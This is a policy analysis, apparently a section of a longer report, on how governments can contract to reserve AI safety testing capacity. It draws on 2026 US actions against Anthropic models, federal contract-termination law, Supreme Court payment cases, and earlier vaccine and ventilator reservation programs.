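The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, issued the June 12 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If CAISI signed a reservation contract, the department would be both customer and regulator.

Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm analysis, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, which required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government had Amazon's finding to act on, but some observers saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

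An order like this could stop a company from carrying out a reservation contract. Suppose a company has promised twenty safeguard engineers at two days' notice and eight of them are foreign nationals. An order covering the model would leave the company with twelve, just when the government is most likely to call on them. The company could then breach its contract with one part of the Commerce Department by obeying another.

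The models returned on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic promised the government access before release, quick reports of ways around its safeguards, and dedicated computing for joint research. A purchase commitment would pay for these things, but the government got them without paying. Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so.

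Companies on better terms with the administration face regulatory risk too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first, after a request from the government. This was milder than Anthropic's shutdown, because OpenAI could plan for it and no existing customers lost a model they were using. But a company that expects commercial sales to cover part of its set-up costs would still have to allow for a delayed launch.

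### Changes inside CAISI

CAISI was also unstable in 2026. Its new director was removed in April, details of its agreements were taken off the Commerce Department's website in May, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer.

None of this canceled an agreement, and CAISI kept testing models, but it could make a contract less valuable to a company. A new director may want different tests from those the company prepared for. A company that hoped to reassure customers with a good public assessment no longer gets one, though a company with a poor result may welcome the change.

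CAISI's lack of influence is probably a bigger problem. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June shutdown, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which followed a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. Even if CAISI honored its contract with a supplier, it might still be unable to protect that supplier from the rest of the government.

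The House bill that would write CAISI into law might help by making the center harder to sideline or abolish, but it would not stop another office from imposing export controls.

### From the June order to the audit deadlines

The administration began the summer by promising not to require licenses for AI models. By December it was announcing dates for outside safety audits.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
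|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 invites developers to submit models for review before release | Voluntary |
| June 4 | Two House members publish the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | None unless Congress passes it |
| June 12 | Commerce puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, with criminal penalties |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls in return for commitments | Commerce can reimpose them |
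| August 1 | The order's deadline for a testing framework passes with no public confirmation | None |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary, with no dates |
| December 3 | The White House and the companies set dates for parts of the accord | Voluntary |

The draft act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report on their safety practices and undergo independent verification. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. On August 3, five senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it would use to restrict models, and how a company could challenge its decisions. They called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to Spencer Fane.

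Under the dates set in December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee at each company review compliance by then. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The accord has no penalties for missing a date (Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026)).

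An agency that planned in May to pay for basic monitoring would have had less reason to do so by December, because the companies had promised to provide much of it for free. A supplier that had built a monitoring service for that agency might have lost its customer.

### When a company expects a mandate

Safety work that companies now do voluntarily may become compulsory, and this affects which contract terms the government and companies will accept today. Suppose Congress is considering a law that would require each large developer to keep an emergency testing unit at its own expense, starting in two years. The government wants a contract to cover those two years.

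As before, the unit costs $60 million to set up and $8 million a year to keep ready. If the law is certain to pass, the company will have to spend the $60 million anyway, so starting two years early costs it only $16 million in upkeep. If the law is certain to fail, the company must recover the full $76 million in those two years. If *p* is the chance that the law passes, the lowest total fee the company can accept is $16 million + (1 − *p*) × $60 million.

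| Chance that the law passes | Lowest total fee for two years | Fee per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $76M | $38M |
| 25% | $61M | $30.5M |
| 50% | $46M | $23M |
| 75% | $31M | $15.5M |
| 100% | $16M | $8M |

The calculation ignores interest and assumes that the unit is worthless to the company after two years if the law fails.

The two sides can easily disagree about how likely a law is. An official who puts the chance at 75% will think $15.5 million a year is fair, while an executive who puts it at 25% will need almost twice as much. Each side also has a reason to mislead the other, since the official can lower the price by making the law sound likely and the executive can raise it by making the law sound unlikely.

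A government may also refuse to pay for something that the law will soon provide for free. This saves money but leaves two years without protection. If there is a 25% chance of a call each year and each call prevents $130 million of harm, two years of protection are worth $60 million after the cost of the calls. If both sides put the chance of a law at 50%, a contract at $46 million is worth signing. If they put it at 25%, the company needs $61 million, slightly more than the protection is worth.

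In this example, the company will accept a lower price because a law is likely, but it might still refuse to sell cheaply. The law may require a different kind of unit, and the company would then have to pay for set-up twice. The rules were unsettled in 2026, so it could be sensible to wait for the final text. Legislators could also take a low price as a sign that the work is cheap and demand more of it.

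Independent evaluators have a simpler reason to delay signing with a government, because an audit requirement brings them other customers. Six rich companies agreed on December 3 to hire auditors within four weeks. An evaluator that had already promised its best staff to CAISI for five years at a fixed price would have to turn some of that work away. A government that wants to reserve independent evaluators should therefore probably sign contracts before an audit requirement takes effect, and expect to pay more if it waits.

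### Emergency compulsion

Hegseth's February threat to use the Defense Production Act raises a similar problem. The act lets the president make companies accept orders for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. It is less clear whether the act could force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so the courts did not have to decide. Lin noted that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

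An official with this power may see little reason to pay a standby fee. If a company already has a testing unit, the government could order it to help and pay only the $10 million running cost of each call. This is the hold-up problem again, because a company that expects such an order won't build the unit. The government can't then get one built in two days by ordering it. Such orders may quickly get the government existing engineers and chips, but they discourage companies from preparing new capabilities.

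It also works badly for tasks that need goodwill. An inspector can check that a factory has delivered a thousand ventilators, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is trying hard to find flaws in a model.

The government's power to compel a company to help in an emergency is still useful as a last resort, particularly against a sole supplier, which then has less room to demand an inflated fee. The threat does least damage when companies believe the government will try to negotiate first and will pay for any compelled work at a rate that covers a share of the set-up cost.

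### What suppliers and investors did

The clearest evidence that political risk changed decisions is the behavior of Anthropic's customers. One partner switched from Claude to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, according to Judge Lin's order. Defense contractors reviewed their reliance on Anthropic, and many looked for ways to end it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the government's actions, and some investors raised similar concerns. Trade associations told the court that contracts had ended and partnerships had stalled, and that their members feared the same treatment. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic or groups supporting its case, though the government did not dispute the account of how defense contractors responded.

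These companies were deciding whether to buy from Anthropic, not whether to sell safety work to the government. No AI developer appears to have publicly said it refused a government safety contract because of these events.

Companies kept signing agreements with the government. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and seven AI companies agreed in the spring to run their systems on classified military networks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, about two months after the designation. Anthropic joined the September accord four days after losing in the appeals court. Investors were also still willing to back Anthropic. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, the largest sum any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care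 dezvoltă Claude*.

These agreements are good evidence that the disputes did not drive AI companies away from the government, but weaker evidence that the companies would build something expensive relying on a government promise. The testing agreements and the accord are voluntary and require little spending that a company couldn't recover. The military agreements offer access to a very large customer. Some companies may also have signed because they had seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

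For a large developer, the standby fee may be small compared with the other business it could lose. Anthropic feared that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If taking a government contract raised the yearly chance of a $2 billion dispute by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $20 million a year, as much as the testing unit's standby fee. A contract might instead make officials more reluctant to harm a company they depend on, but that did not protect Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company even though, according to Freedom Bunker, it used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after their talks had collapsed.

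## What a company can recover when the government withdraws

If the government ends the testing unit's contract early, the company can usually get some money back. How much depends on the kind of contract it signed, and it may have to sue.

### Termination for convenience

Nearly every federal purchase contract lets the government end the work, without breaking the contract, whenever an official decides that this is in the government's interest. This is called termination for convenience. The Supreme Court accepted an early version of this right in 1875, after the Navy stopped buying equipment it no longer needed when the Civil War ended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* (2015), courts have read the right into contracts that don't mention it and have accepted many reasons for using it, such as an agency no longer needing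 the work or a contractor refusing new terms.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause for fixed-price contracts, *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), the government pays the agreed price for work it has accepted. It also pays the company's costs on the unfinished work (including start-up costs), a fair profit on those costs, and the expense of settling the account. Apart from settlement expenses, the total can't exceed the contract price minus what the government has already paid. The company doesn't get expected profit on work it never did, or compensation for wider damage to its business.

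How much the company recovers on the testing unit depends mostly on how many years the government firmly promised. As before, the unit costs $60 million to set up and $8 million a year to keep ready, and the standby fee is $20 million a year.

| What the government promised | How the contract ends | Further payment | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firm years | Termination after two years | About $36M | About $0 |
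| One firm year and four options | Termination after six months | At most $10M | Loss of at least $44M |
| One firm year and four options | No renewal after the first year | $0 | Loss of $48M |

The table leaves out settlement expenses and assumes that the company can't reuse anything it built. With five firm years, the $36 million is the part of the set-up cost that two years of fees have not covered. An official would subtract the value of any equipment the company could reasonably use in its other work. This could cause a long argument, because most of an AI company's chips are useful elsewhere.

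With one firm year, the contract price is only $20 million, which caps the settlement however much the company spent building. The official could also argue that the company would have lost money on a one-year contract, in which case the clause provides for a smaller settlement. Declining to exercise an option isn't a termination, so the company gets nothing unless the contract includes a separate payment for that case.

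None of these payments covers business that the company turned down. Suppose it refused a bank's contract that would have earned it $10 million in profit, to keep its engineers free for the government. It couldn't claim the lost profit, because that wasn't a cost of the government's work. A higher fee on the government contract wouldn't solve this problem, because the company would still lose the fee it expected from the cancelled years. With a fee of $25 million over five firm years, it would expect to make $5 million a year. If the government left after two years, the company would lose the remaining $15 million, apart from any profit the official allowed on its set-up costs.

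Some contracts use a different clause. For commercial services, the government normally pays a share of the price that reflects the work done, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. Set-up costs may be harder to recover on those terms, so a company should find out which clause applies before it starts building.

The company can claim damages for breach of contract if the agency acted in bad faith, for instance by signing a contract it never meant to keep. But according to the Congressional Research Service, courts presume that officials are honest and require "well-nigh irrefragable proof" that an official was dishonest. An agency would probably be within its rights to end the testing contract because the company refused new terms for using its models. Punishing the company for its public statements could still violate the Constitution, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's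 case.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has found that the cost of settling with the company is generally too small to justify continuing a contract that an agency would otherwise end.

### When Congress changes the rules

A new law can destroy a contract's value even if no one terminates the contract. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators encouraged healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. The failing banks owed more than they owned, and regulators let buyers count the difference as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, toward their capital requirements. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this practice. Many banks then fell short of the requirements, and regulators seized two of the three banks whose claims reached the Supreme Court.

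In United States v. Winstar Corp. (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its promises and owed damages, even though the government had invoked two doctrines that often protect it.

Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government doesn't have to compensate its contractors for the effects of general laws and orders. In Horowitz v. United States (1925), a man bought silk from the government, which then restricted rail shipments of silk. The price fell before his silk arrived, but he recovered nothing because the restriction was a public measure and not aimed at his contract.

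Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts won't interpret a contract as limiting the government's power to change the law unless the contract does so in unmistakable terms. Without this rule, a vague promise by one official could restrict what a later Congress can enact.

The justices who ruled for the banks disagreed about why these defenses failed. Four reasoned that the unmistakability rule didn't apply because the banks wanted compensation for a risk the government had agreed to bear, not an exemption from the new law. Three others thought the rule applied but that the promises were clear enough to satisfy it. Some justices also noted that Congress had aimed the 1989 law partly at these promises, which made it hard to describe as a general law that happened to affect a few contracts.

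Congress therefore remained free to change the law, but the government had to pay for the promises it broke. Because the justices were divided, a supplier would be unwise to rely on a court finding such a promise in vague wording. A contract that states who pays when the law changes is much safer.

If Congress barred foreign nationals from working on any advanced AI model and the testing unit lost half its engineers, the company would probably recover nothing under a contract that didn't mention the risk, because the law would be a general one. It would have a much stronger claim if Congress forbade CAISI to pay for testing units. The June export controls are harder to classify, because they targeted one company but the government's stated reason was national security, not a wish to escape a contract.

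Even after Winstar, banks had to prove how much money they would have made under the old rules. Around 400 institutions brought 122 related cases, claiming about $30 billion in total. Glendale Federal, one of the three banks in the original case, won $381 million, while several others received nothing. A testing company would have similar trouble proving how much a change in the rules had cost it, especially if it had never run the unit for a full year.

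### When an agency promises more than it has

Two cases involve Native American tribes and agencies that ran short of money. Under a 1975 law, tribes can take over services such as health care and policing that the federal government would otherwise provide, and the government must pay their overheads in full. Both the law and the tribes' contracts made payment "subject to the availability of appropriations".

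In Cherokee Nation v. Leavitt (2005), two tribes claimed about $7 million for running health services in the 1990s. The Indian Health Service had received more than $1.2 billion a year but said it needed the money for other purposes. The Supreme Court ruled for the tribes without dissent. It held that the agency had to pay them despite its other priorities, because Congress had given it enough unrestricted money to do so.

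In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a capped fund. From fiscal 1994 to 2001, Congress limited what the Interior Department could pay for tribes' overheads, for example to $120.2 million in 2000. The limit was enough to pay any one tribe in full but not all of them, so each year the department paid every tribe the same proportion of its costs, between 77% and 92%. The Court held by five votes to four that the government owed each tribe the full amount, because a contractor can be expected to know the size of the fund but not how much of it the agency has promised to others. The dissenters thought that Congress had clearly capped the total.

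The majority also reasoned that if the government could escape its promises whenever something more urgent came up, companies would either avoid doing business with it or charge extra for the risk of nonpayment. The testing unit's break-even fee rose with the risk of cancellation for the same reason.

The Supreme Court kept an exception for cases where Congress provides money for a particular project with a single contractor. In Sutton v. United States (1921), Congress had provided $23,000 for such a project, and the contractor couldn't recover any more than that. The exception could also apply to a testing company with its own line in the budget. The line makes Congress more likely to fund the unit but can also cap the company's claim. Suppose the contract promises $20 million for the year, but Congress appropriates only "$12 million for an emergency AI testing unit". The company would probably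 have no claim to the other $8 million. If NIST instead paid for the unit from its much larger research account, alongside many other projects, the company could probably claim the full fee.

The Court held that a limit in a statement accompanying a bill, such as the "up to" $10 million for CAISI, doesn't legally restrict an agency unless the law itself contains it. NIST would still be reluctant to ignore such a limit, because the committees that write these statements also write its next budget.

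An official who overspends may be punished under the Antideficiency Act, but the contractor keeps its rights, provided it had a firm promise. The tribes had already done the work they claimed payment for. A testing company would be in a weaker position if the agency had declined to renew an option, or if its contract created no obligation until an official confirmed in writing that the money was available.

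### When Congress blocks the payment

Maine Community Health Options v. United States (2020) concerned payments that Congress itself had stopped. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up new markets in which health insurers had to accept every applicant, no matter how ill. Nobody knew how much it would cost to cover these customers, so the government promised to share insurers' unusually large gains and losses from 2014 to 2016.

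Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That the Federal Government Is Obligated to Pay* (2020) gives the payment formula. If an insurer's costs exceeded 108% of a target, the government owed it 2.5% of the target plus 80% of the costs above that threshold. An insurer with a target of $100 million and costs of $110 million could claim $4.1 million. Insurers with unusually low costs had to pay the government.

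Far more insurers lost money than the government had expected. For three years in a row, Congress added a provision, called a rider, to its appropriations laws to bar the health department from using its main funds for these payments. The department initially paid only 12.6% of what it owed for 2014, and the total shortfall eventually passed $12 billion.

The insurers won by eight votes to one, largely because the act provided that the health secretary "shall pay" them. With those words, Congress created the debt before providing the money. It made other payments in the same act depend on later funding, but not these. The riders cut off one source of money without canceling the debt.

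The wording also gave the insurers a way to sue. The Tucker Act allows claims for money against the federal government, but the claimant needs a contract or another law that creates a right to payment. "Shall pay" created that right, and "may pay" probably would not have. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Maine Community Health Options v. United States*, points out that the Court demanded much clearer wording to cancel the debt than to create it. Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, objected that Congress had never expressly allowed such a lawsuit and called the result "a massive bailout for insurance companies".

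Congress could use similar wording for AI safety. A law might say that the commerce secretary "shall pay" a company $20 million for each year it keeps an approved testing unit ready. A company that did so all year could then sue for that year's fee even if Congress refused to fund it. Only authorizing CAISI to spend $20 million a year, as the House bill would, does not oblige the government to pay a company.

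Even a law saying the government "shall pay" wouldn't guarantee all five years of payments. Congress can repeal an obligation to make future payments, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That The Federal Government Must Reimburse Health Insurers* notes. If Congress repealed the law after two years, the company could keep the fees it had earned but might never recover the rest of its set-up cost.

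### The Judgment Fund

The government usually pays successful claims against it from the Judgment Fund. Ropes & Gray describes the fund as a permanent appropriation, with no fixed limit, for awards that have no other source of payment. Without the fund, the insurers could have won in court and still had to ask Congress for the $12 billion it had already refused to provide.

The fund pays final judgments and settlements, not unpaid invoices, so it helps a company only at the end of a dispute. In ordinary contract cases, the agency is supposed to repay the fund afterward. This gives a small agency like CAISI a reason to avoid losing, but it doesn't get money to the supplier any sooner. A company relying on the Tucker Act must sue within six years.

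### Other transaction agreements

Some of these protections may be missing from military AI deals. Tillipman (2026) reports in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, a Lawfare analysis, that Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an other transaction agreement, which falls outside the standard procurement rules and has largely negotiated terms. It covered two years of prototype work, and its $200 million ceiling did not commit the Pentagon to spending that much. OpenAI did not disclose what kind of agreement it made with the Pentagon in February 2026.

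The standard termination clause doesn't automatically apply to these agreements. Neither does the Contract Disputes Act, which sets out how companies bring claims under ordinary federal contracts. As Tillipman explains, the two sides have only the termination rights, remedies and dispute procedures they negotiate, within the limits of federal law.

A well-advised company could use this freedom to ask for terms that return its full $60 million if the government leaves in the first year, whereas the standard clause would cap the settlement at that year's price. But a company that forgot to negotiate the point could not rely on the standard formula. The government may also be able to leave even if the agreement doesn't mention termination, since courts have sometimes read a right to terminate into agreements outside the standard rules.

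A testing company that supplied its service through a larger contractor might also have to claim unpaid fees from that contractor rather than the government, on whatever terms the two had agreed. The military uses Claude through such an arrangement, on classified networks through Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir.

Tillipman doubts that contracts can control how the military uses AI. Under an ordinary contract, a company that thinks the government is breaking the terms must usually keep working and claim money later. The same problem could arise in a safety contract. If an agency used the reserved engineers to remove a model's safeguards instead of testing them, a payment two years later would not undo the work.

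### English law

The British government has no general right to end a contract whenever it likes, so it usually includes a clause that gives it one. The supplier's compensation depends on that clause. If the government breaks a contract that has no such clause, the supplier can normally claim its lost profit.

English courts have been less generous when Parliament withholds the money. In Churchward v The Queen (1865), the Admiralty had promised a shipowner yearly payments, from money that Parliament would provide, for carrying mail across the English Channel. Parliament then voted that none of the money should go to him, and he lost his claim. American insurers faced a similar ban but won because their right to payment did not depend on later funding.

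English law also limits promises about how the government will use its powers. In The Amphitrite (1921), the owners of a Swedish ship sued over a wartime promise that it could leave a British port. The judge held that the government can't contract away its freedom to act on matters of state, although ordinary commercial contracts do bind it. A British government contract to buy AI testing should therefore be enforceable, but a promise never to restrict the supplier's models might not be.

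### What a claim is worth to a company that has to wait

The companies and tribes in the four Supreme Court cases all won, but they waited a long time.

| Who was claiming | First year in dispute | Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Savings banks | 1989 | 1996 |
| Tribes running health services | 1994 | 2005 |
| Tribes running other services | 1994 | 2012 |
| Health insurers | 2014 | 2020 |

A dispute can also continue after a ruling. The last of the savings bank cases closed in December 2015, 26 years after Congress changed the rules. Many smaller disputes settle much faster, so these cases show what can go wrong rather than the average wait.

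Suppose the testing company has a sound claim for $36 million and the government pays after six years. That payment is worth about $27 million today to a large company that can borrow at 5%, but only about $9 million to a start-up whose investors expect 25% a year. Contract claims usually earn interest, but this helps the large company more. Simple interest of 4% a year would raise the claim's value to about $33 million for the large company and $12 million for the start-up.

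The start-up also has to survive for six years. If it has $5 million in the bank and spends $2 million a month on salaries, it will run out of money in less than three months. It might be able to borrow against the lawsuit, but probably at a high price.

Several health insurers failed before the ruling. Gluck's *Holding Congress to its Word* cites one count of eighteen insurers in the new markets that stopped operating. By the summer of 2016, sixteen of the 23 nonprofit insurers created under the act had failed, and experts consider the riders a contributing factor. By some estimates, nearly a million people lost their coverage as a result. The nonprofits were new companies in an uncertain market, so some might have failed anyway. A court award in 2020 came too late to revive a failed insurer, though it could help pay the insurer's creditors.

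A large AI developer might reasonably sign a contract whose main protection is the right to sue. A $36 million claim is small compared with the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public, and a company of that size can pay lawyers for a decade while it waits. A small evaluation company needs the money by the time the government withdraws. If CAISI offered only a right to sue, it might get bids mainly from the large developers whose models it wants to test, and few from independent evaluators.

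## What earlier reservation programs achieved

Most reservation contracts never go to court, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how these contracts usually turn out. The US government has reserved airliners since the 1950s, cargo ships since the 1990s and vaccine plants since 2012, and the EU has reserved vaccine plants since 2023. For each program, we can ask whether the promised money arrived, whether the capacity was there when the government called on it, and what went wrong.

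### Project BioShield's ten-year fund

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, US officials wanted drugs and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and similar threats, but companies saw almost no private market for them. Congress responded with Project BioShield, which let the health department promise to buy a product years before it was fully developed. Each contract fixed a price and a quantity. The department could pay up to half the total as the company reached development milestones, and paid the rest only on delivery.

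Congress backed these promises with an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion for fiscal 2004 to 2013. Later Congresses removed 41% of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. Of that, they canceled only $25 million outright, moved $1.825 billion to earlier-stage development of the same kinds of products, and moved the rest to flu preparedness and basic research. The field as a whole lost little, but companies with nearly finished products had only $3.3 billion to compete for.

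The first contract failed. In November 2004 the department promised VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, due within three years. VaxGen missed a milestone, and the department terminated the contract in 2006. The company kept only about $2 million, for security upgrades the department had required. Paying for results limited the public's loss, but it left a small company with nearly all the risk and the government without the new vaccine.

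Other contracts did better. By 2014 the department had committed money to twelve products, including 29 million doses of an older anthrax vaccine and 24 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine. The smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a related virus, so the 2022 mpox outbreak tested the stockpile. When the first American cases appeared that May, the government had only about 2,400 usable doses on hand. Millions of older doses had expired, and much of the replacement supply was still in Denmark, where the manufacturer had not yet put it into vials.

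When the ten-year fund ran out, Congress switched to yearly appropriations. It had authorized an average of $560 million a year but provided $255 million for 2014. Developers told Congress that a multiyear fund was essential because it helped them justify projects to their managers and raise money from investors. Their testimony is consistent with companies fearing cancellation, but they stood to gain from a larger fund, and the testimony doesn't show how many projects were abandoned. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Defense Department and NASA manage complex purchases on yearly budgets. It also warns that the longer an advance appropriation lasts, the more likely a later Congress is to move the money elsewhere.

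### Vaccine plants with too little work

In 2012 the health department began reserving factories as well as products. It signed contracts with Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Novartis in North Carolina (CSL Seqirus later took over that plant) and Texas A&M University. The government paid about $400 million toward building and refitting the three sites, and the suppliers added about $205 million. In return, the sites were supposed to be able to supply at least 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic.

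The program funded the plants' set-up but provided little of the money needed to keep them ready. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that keeping one such plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. Before COVID-19, the government spent an average of about $4 million a year on work orders for all three plants combined. CSL Seqirus received no orders and left the program in 2018. An internal review that year found that two of the sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%.

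The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which ran the program, avoided declaring sites ready for some services because a declaration would have obliged it to pay fees it had no money for. It had tried to request the funds from Congress, but the department left them out of its budgets for 2018 to 2020. If a standby fee begins only when the buyer certifies the supplier's work, a buyer short of funds may therefore delay the certification or fail to pay the fee once it is due.

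BARDA had hoped that private customers would keep the plants busy and in practice. But the government's right to use the plants in an emergency drove away some vaccine developers, who feared being forced out. Developers also worried about delays at sites with little experience.

The lack of work did lasting damage because a plant's staff learn to make vaccines reliably by making them. The sites had not hired enough experienced workers or tested their quality controls at full scale. BARDA also found it hard to judge the abilities of an idle plant, so its inspections were more limited. An AI testing team that spent years without work would have the same problem, and officials would find it just as hard to notice.

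### Emergent's Baltimore plant during COVID-19

In 2020 the government spent more than $750 million to reserve capacity at the two remaining sites. It awarded the money without competitive bidding because officials wanted to secure the plants before private buyers could, according to BioProcess International. Emergent's share was a $628 million contract, including $542.7 million to reserve bulk production at its Bayview plant in Baltimore (Fierce Pharma).

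The contract required Emergent to keep the reserved capacity "in a state of readiness", but in April 2020, a month before the award, BARDA had found "substantial evidence" that the plant did not meet manufacturing standards. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found inadequate training and weak protection against contamination. In June the FDA told Emergent that it wasn't ready for commercial production, and Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote privately that "room to improve is a huge understatement". The government added $30 million to the contract in July.

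Most of this account comes from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The report also describes how Emergent employees removed tags that marked possible quality problems in vaccine batches just before an FDA visit in February 2021. The next month, Emergent reported that it had cross-contaminated the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, and production stopped from April to July.

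By August 2022, more than 525 million doses had been wasted, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions Rendered 135* (2022). That total includes 135 million doses that Emergent made after it claimed to have fixed the problems. The FDA did release more than 180 million doses from the plant. Democrats led the investigation into a contract that a Republican administration had awarded, but GAO independently reports that none of the sites could produce vaccine reliably enough to meet the program's goal.

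The government ended the contract in November 2021. It is unclear how much the government had paid by then. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis gives $330 million, citing the health department, while GAO lists $506 million in payments to Emergent for reserved capacity.

Officials estimated that keeping one plant ready for the eight years before the pandemic would have cost $240 million to $480 million. The government paid roughly as much to reserve the Baltimore plant during the emergency, and the plant wasn't ready. Earlier payments might not have prevented the failure, since a badly managed company can also waste a standby fee. But regular orders would have exposed the problems while the government still had time to find another supplier.

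BARDA planned to replace the program with one based on larger manufacturers, whose commercial work keeps their staff in practice. It chose other transaction agreements because companies disliked the accounting and audit rules in ordinary contracts. Managing these agreements requires skilled officials, and in 2022 BARDA had only half the contracting staff it needed. Only 13 of its roughly 80 contracting officers could administer the agreements. An office as small as CAISI would need to hire officers with this skill or borrow them from another agency before it signed anything complicated.

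### Europe's reserved vaccine plants

The EU chose plants that were already in business. In June 2023 it signed a contract with four suppliers, including Pfizer and the Spanish company HIPRA, for a network called EU FAB. According to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response to future* (2023), the plants must keep their equipment up to date, train their staff and watch their supply chains. In a health emergency, if the European Commission decides to buy vaccines, the plants must start production quickly and deliver by the deadlines in separate purchase contracts.

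The European Commission pays €160 million a year to keep six plants on standby, which can together make up to 325 million vaccine doses a year. The fee works out to about €0.49 per dose of yearly capacity, and the purchase contracts set the price of any doses the Commission orders. The contracts can last up to eight years, so the fees could reach €1.28 billion even if the Commission never orders a dose. The companies keep ownership of the plants (European Commission 2022, planning slides), but the Commission has priority in a crisis.

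The money appears to have arrived so far. It comes from the EU's health program, but EU governments have since cut that program's budget, with most of the cut due in 2027. An eight-year contract signed in 2023 would also run well beyond the EU's current long-term budget.

Nobody yet knows whether the EU FAB plants could deliver 325 million doses. The European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations of the Health Emergency Preparedness* (2025) describes the network as ready for quick activation, but the Commission designed and runs the program it is judging. As of that review, the EU had never activated its emergency powers for medical supplies. EU FAB has a better design than the American program because it pays for readiness every year and uses working manufacturers, but only a real order or an unannounced production test would show whether the plants can deliver.

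Germany runs a similar program. In 2022 it signed readiness contracts with five companies or partnerships, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts Signed for Rapid Availability of Vaccines* (2022), and budgeted up to €2.9 billion for them through 2029 (CHEManager (2022)). By September 2025 only three contracts were still running, at a planned cost of €336.1 million for 2026, according to the federal audit office's *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 15* (Bundesrechnungshof (2025)). That is about €112 million per contract, compared with about €27 million per plant in EU FAB. The contracts may cover different amounts of capacity, so the gap doesn't prove that Germany overpaid, but it does show that one government's price gives another little guidance.

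Reservation programs do not always lead to agreements with producers. The European Commission and 23 member states have been trying to guarantee yearly revenue to producers of rarely used antibiotics in return for keeping the drugs on the market and delivering orders within 24 hours. The Commission reports that none of the pilots had led to an agreement with a producer by March 2025.

### The ventilator that never arrived

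US officials expected that a severe flu pandemic would leave hospitals short of ventilators, so in 2010 they hired Newport Medical Instruments, a small California company, to design a portable one that was easy to use. The three-year contract was worth $6.7 million, according to Infection Control Today's *BARDA Funds Development of Next-Generation Portable Ventilators*. The new ventilator was meant to cost less than $3,000, when comparable portable machines cost $6,000 to $30,000 (NS Medical Devices).

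Newport built a prototype that met the price target. Covidien, a much larger manufacturer, then bought Newport before the government had received any ventilators for its stockpile (Constantine Cannon's *The Missing Ventilator Stockpile Was Not Inevitable*). The project ended without supplying any. The failure delayed an affordable ventilator by at least five years, according to a New York Times investigation reproduced by Shannon (2020).

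There are two explanations for this. Covidien already sold ventilators at ordinary prices, so a $3,000 model could have taken sales from its own products. Medtronic, which later bought Covidien, points out that the new machine had not won the approval for use on newborns that the contract required (MassDevice). Both could be true, since a company with little interest in a product may not work hard to fix its remaining problems.

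The takeover is a worrying precedent for AI because the government would probably want small, independent evaluators in its reserve. A large AI developer that bought one might prefer to use the staff on its own models, and might have little interest in a cheap public test that exposed flaws in its products. The $6.7 million contract was too small to matter much to a company of Covidien's size, and a standby fee that keeps an evaluator in business may matter just as little to its buyer.

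The government started again with Philips in 2014. Regulators approved the new ventilator in 2019, but Philips won several extensions, the last of which extended its delivery deadline to June 2021. A House investigation concluded that holding Philips to the original terms would have given the country 10,000 more ventilators when COVID-19 struck, according to TribLive. A company can therefore stay in the program and still deliver too late for an emergency if officials keep extending the deadline.

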